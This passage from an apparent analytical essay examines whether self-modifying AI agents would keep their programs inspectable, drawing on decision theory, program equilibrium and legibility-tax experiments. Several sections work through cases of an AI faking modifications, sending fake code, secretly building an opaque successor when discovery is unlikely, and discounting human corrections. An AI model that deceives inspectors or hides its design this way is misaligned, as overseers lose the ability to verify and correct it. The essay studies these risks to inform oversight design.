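Demski and colleagues say they have in mind agents whose self-modifying actions edit their source code, but they model these actions as changes to the policy because this is simpler. They also ignore details such as the hardware, as long as it runs the software faithfully. These simplifications don't affect whether an agent keeps its goals. But they leave out openness to inspection, the property rivals care about, so the theorems can't show that agents pass it on to their successors.

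The imitations also work only if nobody can look inside the agent. If the rival's engineers open up the robot after it has pretended to solder, they will see that its circuits haven't changed. To fool a thorough examination, the robot would have to leave its circuits in the same state as the real modification would, which amounts to making the modification.

Even if the theorems did apply, they would still allow the agent to change its program. They show only that it does not *strictly* prefer to modify itself, and an agent that is indifferent between two programs may switch from one to the other for no reason. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* proves a theorem about realistic agents that covers every optimal agent, however it breaks ties, whereas earlier work by Hibbard showed only that at least one optimal policy never modifies the agent. But this theorem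 also allows a switch to an unreadable program that acts equally well.

If the agent replaces its program a hundred times, and each time has a 5% chance of picking an unreadable version from several equally good ones, the chance that its program stays readable throughout is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%. A small bonus for readability would break ties in favor of readable versions, though it might not outweigh a real gain in speed.

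### When somebody reads the program

Suppose the two programs do identical work worth 100 units, and a rival provides cooperation worth another 50, but only to an agent whose program the rival's engineers can read. The readable agent gets 150 units and the unreadable one gets 100. They have the same effective behaviour but different utilities, so the fairness assumption is false.

The conclusion of Theorem 1 is false here too. The unreadable agent could adopt the policy "rewrite yourself in readable form, then do the work", which yields 150 if the rewriting itself doesn't lower the payoff. The matching policy without self-modification, "pretend to rewrite yourself, then do the work", yields only 100 because the engineers find the old program still in place. The unreadable agent therefore strictly prefers to modify itself. The readable agent already gets 150 and would lose 50 by becoming unreadable,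 so it stays readable, but only because the fairness assumption fails in this example.

But an outsider can also exploit what it reads. It might learn the lowest price the agent would accept in a negotiation and never offer more. If the readable agent loses 50 units this way, it is left with 50 while the unreadable one still gets 100, so the readable agent now prefers to rewrite itself to be unreadable.

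| What the outsider does | Readable agent | Unreadable agent | Which agent wants to rewrite itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the program | 100 | 100 | Neither |
| Cooperates if it can read the program | 150 | 100 | The unreadable one |
| Exploits what it reads | 50 | 100 | The readable one |

An agent may not know which kind of outsider it is dealing with. If x is the probability that the outsider exploits what it reads, and it otherwise cooperates, the readable program is worth

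100 + 50(1 − x) − 50x = 150 − 100x

and it beats the unreadable program as long as x is below 0.5. In the choice between L and O, the unreadable design also does 30 units more work. L then has to beat 130, so the agent builds it only if x is below 0.2. Even a modest risk of exploitation is enough to make the agent give up a readable design.

Everitt and colleagues make an assumption about observations that excludes both kinds of outsider. The assumption fails when a rival reads the program. They call it mainly technical, and reasonable if the agent's internals have some integrity.

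Part of Theorem 1 still holds under a weaker fairness assumption, that an agent's results depend only on its effective behaviour and on whether the engineers can read its program. The proof then works for any self-modification that leaves the program as readable as the imitation would, so the agent has no strict preference for such changes. Changes that affect readability need a separate calculation, like the ones in the table, and the answer depends on how outsiders behave.

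### Inspectors who respond only to behaviour

A defender of the fairness assumption can reply that looking inside an agent isn't unfair in itself. In Newcomb's problem, a person may take a closed box, or that box and another containing $1,000. A reliable predictor has put $1 million in the closed box only if it predicted that the person would take just that box. *Functional Decision Theory* (2017), which defends a rival to the two standard decision theories, counts this problem as fair because the predictor rewards and punishes people only for their actions. It would be unfair if the predictor scanned someone's brain, discovered which decision theory they followed, and punished them for following it.

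By the same reasoning, engineers could read an AI's program only to find out whether it would attack. If the rival cooperates with every AI that wouldn't attack, it treats two agents with the same effective behaviour the same way, so Theorem 1 still applies.

The assumption in Theorem 1 compares whole policies, so it allows a rival to refuse cooperation because of an attack that the AI would have launched in a crisis that never happens. *Functional Decision Theory* uses a narrower standard, under which an outcome may depend only on the agent's behaviour in the situation at hand.

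This reply rescues the theorem, but it doesn't keep the agent readable. An inspector who always knows what an agent would do will accept a peaceful agent even if its program is hard to read. Both programs in the example are then worth 150, and the agent is again indifferent between them. In the choice between L and O, the agent builds O, just as it would if it could easily prove to the rival that O won't attack. The rival loses nothing, because an inspector like this can inspect O.

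Real inspectors can't do this for every program, but some inspection methods are still fair in the required sense. An inspector who only tests an AI's outputs will get the same results from two programs with the same policy. The Airlock, the sandbox that requires a proof with every action, is also fair because the proofs are among the agent's outputs. Neither method gives the agent a reason to prefer a readable program.

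Engineers who read the program may care only about its behaviour, but they can respond only to what they have found out about that behaviour, and this depends on how the program is written. A cautious engineer will reject a program they can't understand, even if it is peaceful. Similarly, the programs in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016) act on what they can prove about each other with limited resources.

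The agent's incentive therefore depends on how much the engineers' verdict differs between programs that behave alike. In the original comparison of L and O, the agent built L only if its chance of acceptance was more than 60 percentage points higher than O's. If the engineers accept 95% of peaceful readable programs and 20% of peaceful unreadable ones, the agent builds L. If better tools let them accept 80% of the peaceful unreadable programs, it builds O. The engineers would then depend less on readable programs, but they would still reject one in five peaceful unreadable ones, and these figures don't measure how often they would accept a hostile program.

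Asking an agent for its source code, so that the program counts as one of its outputs, does not make the reading of programs fair. Two agents that send different code do have different policies, but an unreadable agent could send the code of a readable one. The two agents would then have the same policy, and engineers who believed what they received would cooperate with both. To catch the deception, the engineers would have to compare the code with what is running on the machine. This requires looking inside the agent, so their verdict would again depend on something outside its policy.

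### Later work on the theorems

Later work has tried to make the agents more realistic. In notes on the project, abramdemski (2025) describes an attempt to improve the theorems by letting instances of UDT communicate. *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* addresses the assumption that an agent knows how good its future choice will be. If the agent overestimates the possible gain from a self-modification by at most ε in this step, its preference for any self-modification is also at most ε. The paper shows that, under further conditions, the average error shrinks towards zero as the agent learns.

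The paper assumes fairness throughout, meaning that a self-modification and its imitation have equal true values. The agent's *estimates* of those values may differ for a while, but they move towards equality as it learns. In the example with the cooperative rival, the true values differ by 50 units, so learning cannot remove the difference.

One of the paper's results could even lead an inspected agent into a mistake. The result requires the agent to keep exploring, trying every combination of ordinary actions repeatedly but less and less often. Under the fairness assumption, the agent can learn what an irreversible self-modification is worth by trying the imitation, so it never has to carry out the modification itself.

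Suppose a readable agent tests what would happen if it became unreadable by pretending to make the change. The engineers look inside and find the same readable program, so the rival goes on cooperating. The agent gets 150 units and concludes that the real change would also be worth 150. It then has no reason not to make the change, but if it does, its utility falls to 100. If the rival has left for good by the time the agent learns this, becoming readable again won't bring it back.

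The paper also leaves open what happens when a successor forms its own probabilities instead of sharing its predecessor's, as would usually happen when an AI hands over to a newly designed replacement. The predecessor would then have to predict both how a successor with different beliefs will value the rival's cooperation and how the rival's engineers will judge the new design.

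## The argument that inspectability would be traded away

An agent that knows exactly what its inspectability is worth may still decide to give it up. The argument that it would do so sooner or later has four premises:

1. The best opaque design for a successor is more capable than the best inspectable one.
2. Capability helps with almost any goal, so the agent wants more of it.
3. The agent weighs inspectability against its other goals and doesn't always put it first.
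4. The gain from an opaque design grows with every generation, without limit.

If all of this is true, the gain eventually exceeds whatever value the agent places on inspectability, and it builds an opaque successor.

### Why better designs might be harder to inspect

Inspectable designs are a subset of all designs, so the best design overall is at least as capable as the best inspectable one. The argument needs a stronger claim about capability, because the best inspectable design might be only slightly less capable, or equally capable.

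Wyeth's 2025 post *Glass box learners want to be black box* gives reasons to expect self-modifying agents to become harder to inspect. Wyeth thinks one could write a fairly short program for intelligence, but he expects it to learn and modify itself until it looks like noise. He calls the post intuitive speculation, with some mathematics in support.

Part of his case comes from experience with neural networks, which become very complicated as they learn even though the algorithms that train them are fairly simple. He also points out that a file compressed as far as possible looks random, because any visible pattern would allow further compression. If understanding the world means finding short descriptions of it, an agent that understands a great deal may look like noise from outside. But a compressed novel also looks random, and anyone with the right software can expand it into readable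 text. An inspector would need similar software for the agent.

According to Blum's speedup theorem, which Wyeth also cites, some problems have no fastest program because a much faster one always exists. A commenter on the post sketches how a program can become faster by looking up the results of some long calculations in a table instead of running them. Eventually the table includes results that can't be proved from the standard axioms of mathematics, so an inspector who reads the program can't confirm them, even though they are correct. The problems in the theorem are artificial, but they show how a program can gain speed by leaving out steps an inspector would want to follow.

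The most precise support comes from Legg, in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (2006). Legg considers programs that predict the next symbol in an endless sequence of 0s and 1s. A predictor learns a sequence if it makes no more mistakes after some point. The complexity of a sequence or a predictor, written K, is the length of the shortest program that produces it. Legg proves that if a predictor p can learn every sequence of complexity up to n, then

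K(p) > n − c

where c is a constant that doesn't depend on p or n. The proof is short:

1. Take any predictor p and build a sequence by running p on the symbols so far and always writing the opposite of its prediction.
2. The predictor gets every symbol of this sequence wrong, so it never learns it.
3. The program that writes the sequence consists of p and a few extra lines, so the sequence has a complexity of at most K(p) + c.
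4. If p learns every sequence of complexity up to n, this one must be more complex than n. So K(p) + c is greater than n.

Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff induction*, traces the underlying difficulty with universal prediction to the philosopher Hilary Putnam's criticism of Rudolf Carnap's inductive logic.

Legg's second theorem limits what anyone can prove about such predictors. Any consistent formal system that can express the claim has some level of complexity beyond which it can't prove that a particular predictor learns every sequence up to that level. If it could, a short program could search through all proofs, find one, and print the predictor, which would be simple after all. Legg estimates that the level is around 1,000 for reasonable systems. But the theorem is about how well an AI predicts, and the rival needs to know whether it will attack.

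The requirement that predictors be complex also has an exception. Legg shows that one short predictor can learn to predict every sequence whose nth symbol some program can produce in fewer than 2ⁿ steps, at least from some point on. This covers practically anything a computer could generate. The short predictor runs all programs of up to n symbols for 2ⁿ⁺¹ steps each and copies one that matches what it has seen so far. After 50 symbols, this can take about 5 × 10³⁰ steps. So the theorem doesn't show that a good predictor of ordinary events must be complex, though the only simple one Legg offers is too slow to use. He expects an analysis that limits both the sequences and the predictors to be much harder.

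Even a very complex program can be easy to inspect. A telephone directory has high complexity in Legg's sense, and anyone can look up a number in it. Another commenter on Wyeth's post notes that an AI needs to know that tyres are usually black, along with countless similar facts. It has to learn and store any that its designers don't write into the program. That makes the AI large, but whether engineers can find what they need in it depends on how it organises what it has learned.

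Another comment raises two objections to Wyeth's argument. The first is that capable systems could keep much of their readable structure, for example if they consist of programs that people can combine and break into parts, although this might not make their behaviour predictable. The second is that a system is much easier to improve for anyone who understands it. Suppose each round of work raises the value of a readable design by 25%, because the agent can see its faults, but raises the value of an opaque design by only 15%. A readable design that starts at 100 then overtakes an opaque one that starts at 130 in the fourth round, by 244 to 227.

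This is a good objection to the idea that agents will end up with designs they don't understand. But an agent can understand a design that the rival's engineers cannot inspect.

### What readability has cost in experiments

A Go master who could play only moves he can justify in words would probably play worse, because much of his skill lies in judgements he can't explain. He might also start inventing justifications for moves he chose for other reasons. Researchers have found a similar loss of performance in language models.

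Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, trained models from OpenAI's GPT-4 family on school mathematics. When they rewarded a model only for correct answers, it became more accurate, but people with limited time found its solutions hard to check. They then rewarded it for correct solutions that also convinced a smaller model, the verifier. In a second role, the larger model argued for wrong answers, which made the verifier harder to fool. During this training, people got better at judging the honest solutions but worse at judging the dishonest ones.

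The easily checked model solved about 60% of the problems, compared with about 80% for the model trained only for correctness. Kirchner and colleagues call this kind of loss a *legibility tax*.

Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, avoided nearly all of the tax by dividing the work between two models. A solver learns only to find the right answer. A translator then rewrites the solution so that a smaller model can check it, keeping the solver's final answer. On 1,024 test problems, the solver got 57.0% right and the translator 56.9%. A single model trained on both tasks together got 22.3%.

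The models were small, and Kim and Lee did not test whether people found the translations easier to check. They also suspect that the single model did badly partly because it had no chance to reason before writing its solution. The main limitation for the rivals is that the translator preserves the solver's answer but not its reasons. If the agent built O and attached a translator, the engineers could check O's answers more easily, but they would learn little about what else O might do.

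In the example of L and O, the inspectable design gives up 30 of 130 units, or 23%. The easily checked model of 2024 gave up 25% of the accuracy it could have had. Kim and Lee's single model gave up 61%, and their translator gave up 0.2%. The invented 23% is within the measured range, but that range is too wide to be much use for predicting what a future agent would have to give up.

Developers can also try to make the network itself easier to read. Weight-sparse training forces most of its weights to zero, which leaves far fewer connections to follow. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) compares sparse networks with ordinary ones that predict text about equally well. For a set of simple tasks, the part of the network that performs the task was about 16 times smaller in the sparse networks. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*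 (2026) reports that a substantial share of the nonzero weights in sparse networks can be explained one at a time, which is not true of ordinary networks.

Making a network of a given size sparser lowers its performance. But a larger sparse network can be both more capable and easier to read than a smaller one, so AI can advance without becoming less readable. A builder with a reason to keep its design readable can give up part of each performance gain to do so. However, *Understanding AI from the Inside* reports that weight-sparse training currently takes substantially more computation than ordinary training, and that readability is hard to preserve beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

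Pushing too hard for readability can also reduce both readability and performance. *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers* (2026) describes a 125-million-parameter network trained to push its units towards clear-cut signals. When this pressure passed a certain point, some units gave the same signal whatever the input, which made them clear but useless. Requiring the signals to vary restored both, though each result comes from a single training run.

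Capability and openness are much less regularly connected in models that reason in writing. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) finds only a weak link between how capable a model is and how well its written reasoning lets an observer monitor it. In one small model, Qwen3-4B, greater capability went with worse monitorability in mathematics and better monitorability in programming.

A new architecture doesn't necessarily make reasoning harder to monitor. DiffusionGemma produces text in blocks, and *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) finds it about as easy to monitor as Gemma, its conventional counterpart. This may be partly because it still works through the blocks in order. However, the paper also suggests that the model may sometimes reason in ways that don't appear in the text.

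Inspectable designs will therefore probably have some disadvantage in most cases, though its size depends heavily on the method. None of these experiments tested whether an inspector could tell if an agent would attack.

### Would the agent want the extra capability?

The classic argument that inspectability would be traded away comes from *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2008), which describes tendencies that advanced AI systems will have "unless explicitly counteracted". One of these is a drive to improve themselves. In a talk on the paper, which he published in 2009 as *AGI-08 Talk*, Omohundro describes a robot whose only goal is to play chess. If it finds a more efficient algorithm, it will play better for the rest of its existence, so it has a strong reason to look for one. A system with almost any other goal has the same reason to improve itself.

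Omohundro doubts that designers can prevent this by making an AI averse to changing its own code, because the AI might build other agents instead, as the robot on Armstrong's grid does.

Some of the behavior Omohundro predicts would help an inspector. A self-improving AI would try to understand itself in detail before changing anything. It would also try to state its goals explicitly, even if its designers had left them implicit in an algorithm, so that later versions could serve them. Engineers might find such a statement easier to locate than goals spread across billions of weights. But only the AI itself needs to understand its design and goals, and Omohundro expects it to guard its utility function closely.

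Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects that arguments of this kind conflate the claim that something, such as power or money, would help an agent achieve its goals with the claim that the agent will pursue it. Thorstad could use more money, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. An agent with several goals may likewise refuse to sacrifice one of them, even if doing so would help it achieve the others.

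His main target is the claim that AIs would seek enough power to disempower humanity. The argument about inspectability assumes only that the agent would break one agreement, or let it lapse, to get a more capable successor. People who would never rob a bank often break agreements or let them lapse when they gain from it.

Still, Thorstad's point about multiple goals is a serious objection to the third premise. People don't always give up honesty when offered a large enough reward, and an AI might treat inspectability the same way. Thorstad reports asking GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up its research if its sole aim were to cure cancer as fast as possible. It refused on moral grounds. This is evidence that the model recognises competing aims, but an answer to a hypothetical question is weak evidence of what an agent would do when designing a successor.

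In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) accepts some truth in the idea that power is useful for many goals. He thinks the idea may not predict much, because an agent's options often can't be ranked by power without knowing what the agent wants. Capability can be just as hard to rank. If O is better at chemistry and L is better at negotiation, an agent that mainly wants to negotiate has no reason to build O. The premise is safest when O is better at nearly everything.

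### What happens when the stakes double

Suppose O really is better, and the agent gets 40 units for each inspectable generation. The value of both designs on the agent's task doubles every generation. This example leaves out the rival's cooperation.

| Generation | L on the task | O on the task | Gap | L with the bonus | The agent builds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 130 | 30 | 140 | L |
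| 2 | 200 | 260 | 60 | 240 | O |
| 3 | 400 | 520 | 120 | 440 | O |

The first successor is inspectable and has the same utility function as its builder, including the bonus. It then builds an opaque agent, because building an inspectable one would lose it 60 units and the bonus is still only 40.

The original agent would also choose O if it could control its successor's choice. By its own standards, L followed by O is worth 140 + 260 = 400 units over two generations, while L followed by another L is worth 140 + 240 = 380.

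Agents can therefore preserve their goals without preserving inspectability. Omohundro expects agents to preserve their goals, and the agents in this example do so perfectly. But they are willing to sacrifice at most 40 units for inspectability, and by the second generation keeping it would require sacrificing more.

The result would be even worse if the agent got a single payment of 40 units on the condition that every generation stayed inspectable. Over two generations, staying with L would be worth 100 + 200 + 40 = 340 units, while building O both times would be worth 130 + 260 = 390. The agent would build O immediately, because it would gain nothing from keeping one generation inspectable if the next was going to be opaque.

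A larger bonus only postpones the change. In generation n, the gap is 30 × 2ⁿ⁻¹, so a bonus of 4,000 units per generation is enough for eight generations, and a bonus of 4 million is enough for eighteen. Each doubling of the bonus adds one generation. Slower growth also postpones the change. If task values rise by only 10% each time, the original bonus of 40 lasts for four generations, and the fifth agent is opaque.

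The result depends on the gap growing without limit, which might not happen. If better tools halve O's percentage advantage over L each time the task value doubles, the gap stays at 30 and the agent keeps building L.

The gap can also stop growing because of what the agent wants. The units in the table measure utility, and an agent that produces twice as much doesn't necessarily get twice the utility from it. Suppose its utility rises with the logarithm of its output. A design that produces 30% more than another is then worth the same extra amount at any scale, because

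log(1.3x) − log(x) = log(1.3)

whatever x is. If that amount is 30 units in the first generation, it is 30 units in the hundredth, and a bonus of 40 is always enough. An agent whose total utility on the task has an upper limit also can't gain more and more from opacity.

Thorstad uses the term *rapid swamping* for the possibility that an AI values some goal so highly that a feasible amount of success would outweigh the harm of disempowering humanity. He argues that nobody has given a good reason to expect this. The table shows how a much smaller commitment can be outweighed in a similar way, even if nobody gives the agent extreme values. The designers only have to measure the task by a quantity that keeps growing and the commitment by one that doesn't.

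### A bonus that grows, and an absolute priority

Designers could avoid this by making the bonus a percentage. If the bonus is 40% of L's value on the task, L brings 140 units in the first generation and O brings 130. In the second generation, L brings 280 and O brings 260, and L stays ahead however large the numbers become.

To do this, the agent gives up 23% of what it could achieve on its task in every generation. By the tenth generation, the loss comes to 15,360 units. The designers also have to set the size of the bonus before anyone knows how good future opaque designs will be. In the 2024 experiment, the model trained only for correctness solved a third more problems than the easily checked one, so a 40% bonus would have been enough. The same bonus would have failed with Kim and Lee's solver, which got more than two and a half times as many problems right as their single model.

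An agent that gives inspectability absolute priority compares designs on inspectability first and uses task value only to break ties. In the twentieth generation, it gives up about 15.7 million units of task value by doing this.

Uncertainty causes a bigger problem. Suppose one design has a 99.99% chance of being inspectable and is worth 200 units, and another has a 99.991% chance and is worth 1 unit. An absolute priority on inspectability, taken literally, requires the agent to build the second. The agent might satisfy that priority even better by building nothing and continuing to run the program that the engineers have already examined. Such an agent is safe from the rival's point of view, but its owners will be tempted to replace it with one that gets more done.

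A threshold is more practical. The agent could choose the most valuable design among those with at least a 99% chance of being inspectable. It would still refuse to build O, and it could keep improving. But each handover would carry a risk of up to 1% that the successor isn't inspectable, and that risk adds up over a long line of successors.

### Learners that lose the ability to learn

In *Utility-Learning Tension in Self-Modifying Agents*, Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025) study a similar loss in the mathematics of machine learning. They ask when a program that can change how it learns would ruin its ability to learn from examples by making changes that increase its utility.

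Wang and colleagues measure a learner's capacity by the size of the largest set of examples it could fit however they were labelled. Straight lines have a capacity of three, because they can separate three suitably placed points on a page into two groups in every possible way but can't do this for any set of four. Enough examples are guaranteed to bring a learner close to the best rule available to it, wherever the examples come from, only if its capacity is limited. Wang and colleagues prove that a self-modifying learner keeps this guarantee if and only if a single limit applies to every version it could turn itself into.

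Wang and colleagues then describe a learner whose utility rises with its capacity and never falls when it fits its current data better. It can always make a small change that adds capacity and fits the data it has. Each such change increases its utility, so it keeps making them until the guarantee is lost. The built-in reward for capacity is a strong assumption, and they use it only to prove that this loss must happen. Without the reward, a learner may still lose the guarantee if nothing stops it from adding capacity.

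Under their remedy, the learner accepts a change only if it improves results on separate data by a set margin and keeps capacity below a cap, which can rise as more data comes in. In their experiments, a learner without the cap ended with an error score of 0.409 on new data, and a learner that followed both rules ended with 0.350.

The comparison with inspectability isn't exact, because the learner's utility function places no value on being able to learn, whereas the agent in the table values inspectability but values something else more. In both cases, though, the property disappears while the utility function stays the same. The cap works because the learner can't give it up to gain utility, and a gate that every successor must pass can't be given up that way either. The cap wouldn't make the learner readable, since a network can be small enough to learn reliably and still be far too large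 for an engineer to follow.

In a later paper, *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026), Wang, Dorchen and Jin apply the idea to *teachability*, an agent's ability to keep learning from human correction after it changes itself. They describe an agent that learns both from success at its task and from people's corrections. If corrections tend to lower its utility, it may gradually give them less weight. It keeps improving at its task and still runs the procedure for taking corrections, but they have less and less effect.

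They support this with a small study on artificial data, in which visible competence hardly changed while corrections became less effective. They don't claim to have found this in deployed systems. An agent could become harder to read in the same gradual way, which is another reason for the rivals to hold every generation to the same standard.

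## The argument that inspectability would be kept because it is useful

If an agent makes itself unreadable, outsiders may refuse to deal with it, and it may lose track of what its successor wants. Either risk could be reason enough to stay inspectable, even for an agent that doesn't value openness for its own sake.

### Programs that read each other

Game theorists have studied deals between agents that can read each other's code. In Filan's interview *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium*, Oesterheld explains the idea with a version of the Prisoner's Dilemma. Each player can either defect, which raises their own utility by 1, or cooperate, which raises the other player's utility by 3. If both cooperate, they get 3 each, and if both defect, they get 1 each. But defecting brings a player 1 more than cooperating whatever the other player does, so two selfish players both defect.

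Now let each player submit a program that chooses for them after reading the other's program. One such program cooperates if the other program is identical to it and defects otherwise. If both players submit it, they get 3 each. If only one does, it defects and the other player gets at most 1. Neither player can therefore gain by switching programs alone, and a pair of programs with this property is called a *program equilibrium*.

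This gives agents a reason to let others read their code, but it prevents them from building better successors. Critch points out that adding even a comment to one of the programs makes the other defect, so an agent with such a partner could only build exact copies of itself.

*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) replaces the comparison of code with a proof. Its program FairBot cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. When two FairBots play, each one's choice depends on what it can prove about the other's. They cooperate because of Löb's theorem, which also stops an agent from fully trusting a successor that reasons as it does. Let A be "the first FairBot cooperates" and B be "the second FairBot cooperates", and let □ again mean "there is a proof that".

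1. Each FairBot cooperates if it can prove that the other will, so □B → A and □A → B.
2. A proof of "A and B" would yield a proof of each part, so □(A and B) → (A and B).
3. By Löb's theorem, "A and B" is therefore provable. Both programs find a proof and cooperate.

Two FairBots can be written in different programming languages and even use different formal systems, provided that the systems share enough of their logic. A company could therefore replace its AI with a better one and keep a FairBot's cooperation, as long as the FairBot could prove that the new AI would cooperate.

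FairBot also cooperates with a program that cooperates with everyone, although it would get 4 instead of 3 by defecting. Barasz and colleagues' second program, PrudentBot, defects against that program and gets the 4. It cooperates only if it can also prove that its opponent would defect against a program that always defects. So an agent that lets others read its code should not cooperate unconditionally.

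Barasz and colleagues ask whether their results mean that sufficiently intelligent and rational agents will cooperate. They answer "no, not yet", because perfectly reliable exchange of code is artificial and the proofs might take far too long to find. Their programs also treat two opponents the same whenever there is a proof in arithmetic, however long, that the two always act alike. A cooperative program whose code is too tangled to read can therefore do as well as one with clear code.

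### Readers with limited time

Tangled code becomes a disadvantage when its reader has limited time to analyze it. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, study programs that consider only proofs of up to k characters. One of them, DUPOC, defects unless it finds a proof that its opponent will cooperate. Another, CUPOD, cooperates unless it finds a proof that its opponent will defect.

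When k is large, two CUPODs defect against each other and two DUPOCs cooperate, even though CUPOD seems friendlier. Critch and colleagues put the DUPOC case to about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty, and around 95% expected the proof search to fail. The explanation is again Löb's theorem, in a version for proofs of limited length. DUPOCs look for a proof of cooperation, and CUPODs look for a proof of defection. Both would bring about the outcome if they found a proof of it, and this is enough to guarantee that such a proof exists.

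A rival that behaves like DUPOC gives the agent a reason to stay readable when it chooses between L and O. The rival cooperates only if it can verify the agent's cooperation in time, so it gives nothing to an agent made of "spaghetti code", even a friendly one. L then yields 150 units, compared with 130 for O.

A rival that behaves like CUPOD does the opposite and cooperates when it can't work out what O will do. O then brings 180 units, which gives the agent a strong reason to be opaque. With a proof limit of ten characters, for example, CUPOD cooperates even with a program that always defects, because the proof that the program defects is longer than that. With a limit of a billion characters, CUPOD finds the proof and defects.

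Better inspection can even end existing cooperation. Two CUPODs with very small limits cooperate because neither can prove anything about the other. If they get enough time to read each other, both defect. Critch and colleagues therefore suggest that institutions become more like DUPOC before revealing their inner workings. The two companies could do this by agreeing what evidence would reassure them before they open their AIs to inspection.

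Critch and colleagues could not prove what happens when a DUPOC meets a CUPOD, although each program is only a few lines long. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) have since settled the question in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*. They also study programs that receive only partial information about each other. In their Prisoner's Dilemma experiments, more transparency led to more cooperation.

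That supports the argument from trade, but Duclaux and colleagues see it as a possible danger. Some safety methods rely on AIs to check or challenge each other, and AIs that can read each other may find it easier to collude against the people in charge. The rivals should therefore be clear about whether their agreement makes each AI readable to the other company's engineers or only to that company's AI.

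### An AI that makes its goals easier to read

Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function*, describe an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips. Its programmers start to fear it and might turn it off. The AI considers promising to look after them, but realises that it would break the promise once it no longer feared being turned off. So it changes its goals to give the programmers' wishes as much weight as paperclips. This serves its original goal, because it will make more paperclips if it stays on.

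The programmers then read that an AI might pretend to be friendly until it is too powerful to stop. In response, the AI rewrites its code to make its goals more transparent. A plain description of its goals would be the same as before, but people can now understand the algorithm that determines them much more easily. The AI had also considered only pretending to change its goals, but decided the programmers were too likely to catch it.

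Miller and colleagues expect an AI to change its goals in this way if it cares how others treat it, others can at least partly observe its goals, and the change serves its old goals. They think many AIs may end up with goals that others can easily verify by looking at the AIs' code.

Staying opaque could also arouse suspicion. Miller and colleagues imagine a spell that forces its caster to tell the truth. Once everybody knows you could cast it before a business negotiation, they trust you less if you don't. Similarly, if the rival's engineers know that the AI could have built L, they can draw conclusions from its decision to build O even if they can't read O.

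### Outsiders who exploit what they read

Being readable also has disadvantages in a negotiation or conflict. In another example from Miller and colleagues, an AI defends a castle that is equally likely to be strong or weak. An attacker who knows it is strong leaves it alone, and one who knows it is weak destroys it. An attacker who isn't sure only raids the surrounding fields.

If everyone knows that the AI can't lie, it will announce that the castle is strong whenever this is true, so its silence reveals that the castle is weak. Suppose the AI loses 100 units if the castle is destroyed and 20 in a raid. An AI that can't lie loses 50 on average, while one that everyone knows might lie always loses 20. An AI whose knowledge of the castle anyone can read would also lose 50 on average.

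This is a good reason not to let a rival read everything, and companies already act on it. In Filan's interview, Oesterheld notes that firms don't want to show competitors how their trading programs work, because one side's gain is usually the other's loss. But the rivals' agreement only requires them to know one thing, such as whether the AI will attack. Miller and colleagues suggest that AIs could submit their code to a program that reveals only their utility functions. A program that reported only whether an AI would attack could keep the castle's strength secret, if both companies trusted the program.

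An AI may also make its goals readable in order to threaten and exploit a rival. Miller and colleagues describe two agents that have to split $100 and get nothing if they can't agree. An agent that visibly won't accept less than $80 will probably get that much, but two such agents will get nothing.

### A readable routine in front of an opaque agent

An agent might be a good partner without being fully readable. It could build O and have O deal with the rival only through a short, clear routine, much like the payment filter described earlier. The agent then gets 180 units, and trade gives it no reason to build L.

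The argument from trade therefore shows only that agents have a reason to keep their dealings with outsiders readable, and those dealings might be a very small part of what they do. Even that conclusion depends on O being unable to switch the routine off, rewrite it or act without it.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, set up something similar with language models. Each player was a copy of the model Kimi K2, which wrote a readable program to play ten rounds of a game. It then saw the scores and the opponent's program and wrote a new one, and this was repeated ten times. Some players were told to deceive when it would help, and they put feints in their code, but they did not score much better than their opponents.

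In a separate test, models read programs for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and predicted whether each would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperates. The best model was right 88% of the time when the programs had uninformative names. So AI inspectors can often work out what a short program will do. But reading the current program doesn't reveal what the network that wrote it will write next.

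### Showing one program and running another

*Self-modification as a game theory problem*, a 2017 forum post, argues that an agent faces the same difficulty with a successor as with a rival. In both cases, it needs the other agent's actions to serve its goals, but can't fully understand an agent as powerful and complex as itself. The post suggests that an agent might as well judge a proposed successor with the same code it uses to deal with other agents. If so, an agent that cooperates only with agents it can read would build only successors it can read.

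One commenter objects that a stranger's code proves nothing, because the stranger could send fake code. Another replies that an agent doesn't have this problem with its own successor. The agent can create the successor inside a test environment and examine it in detail, so it knows that it is looking at the real program.

The reply is convincing, but it helps only the agent that builds the successor. The rival's engineers still have to check that the code they receive is the code that runs.

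Another comment describes how two AIs could both see a successor as its builder does. They agree on a design for a joint successor, build it where both can monitor it, gradually transfer their resources to it, and shut themselves down. A critic points out that either AI could cheat when both are supposed to shut down at the same moment.

The companies could use a more modest version, in which the rival's engineers watch the AI build L and switch it on. The handover may be the best time to inspect, because the engineers can see which program goes into the machine. But watching the handover doesn't stop the AI from building O somewhere else, or from replacing L a month later.

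### How likely does discovery have to be?

Suppose the agent can build O in secret, and the rival cooperates unless it finds out. If p is the chance of discovery, and the agent loses all 50 units of cooperation when that happens, then

O in secret: 130 + 50(1 − p) = 180 − 50p

L: 100 + 50 = 150

L is worth more than O only if p, the chance of discovery, is greater than 0.6. If p is 0.5, O is worth 155 and the agent builds it.

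A penalty lowers this threshold. If the agent also forfeits a deposit worth F units on discovery, L is better when p exceeds 30 / (50 + F). A deposit of 50 units halves the threshold to 0.3.

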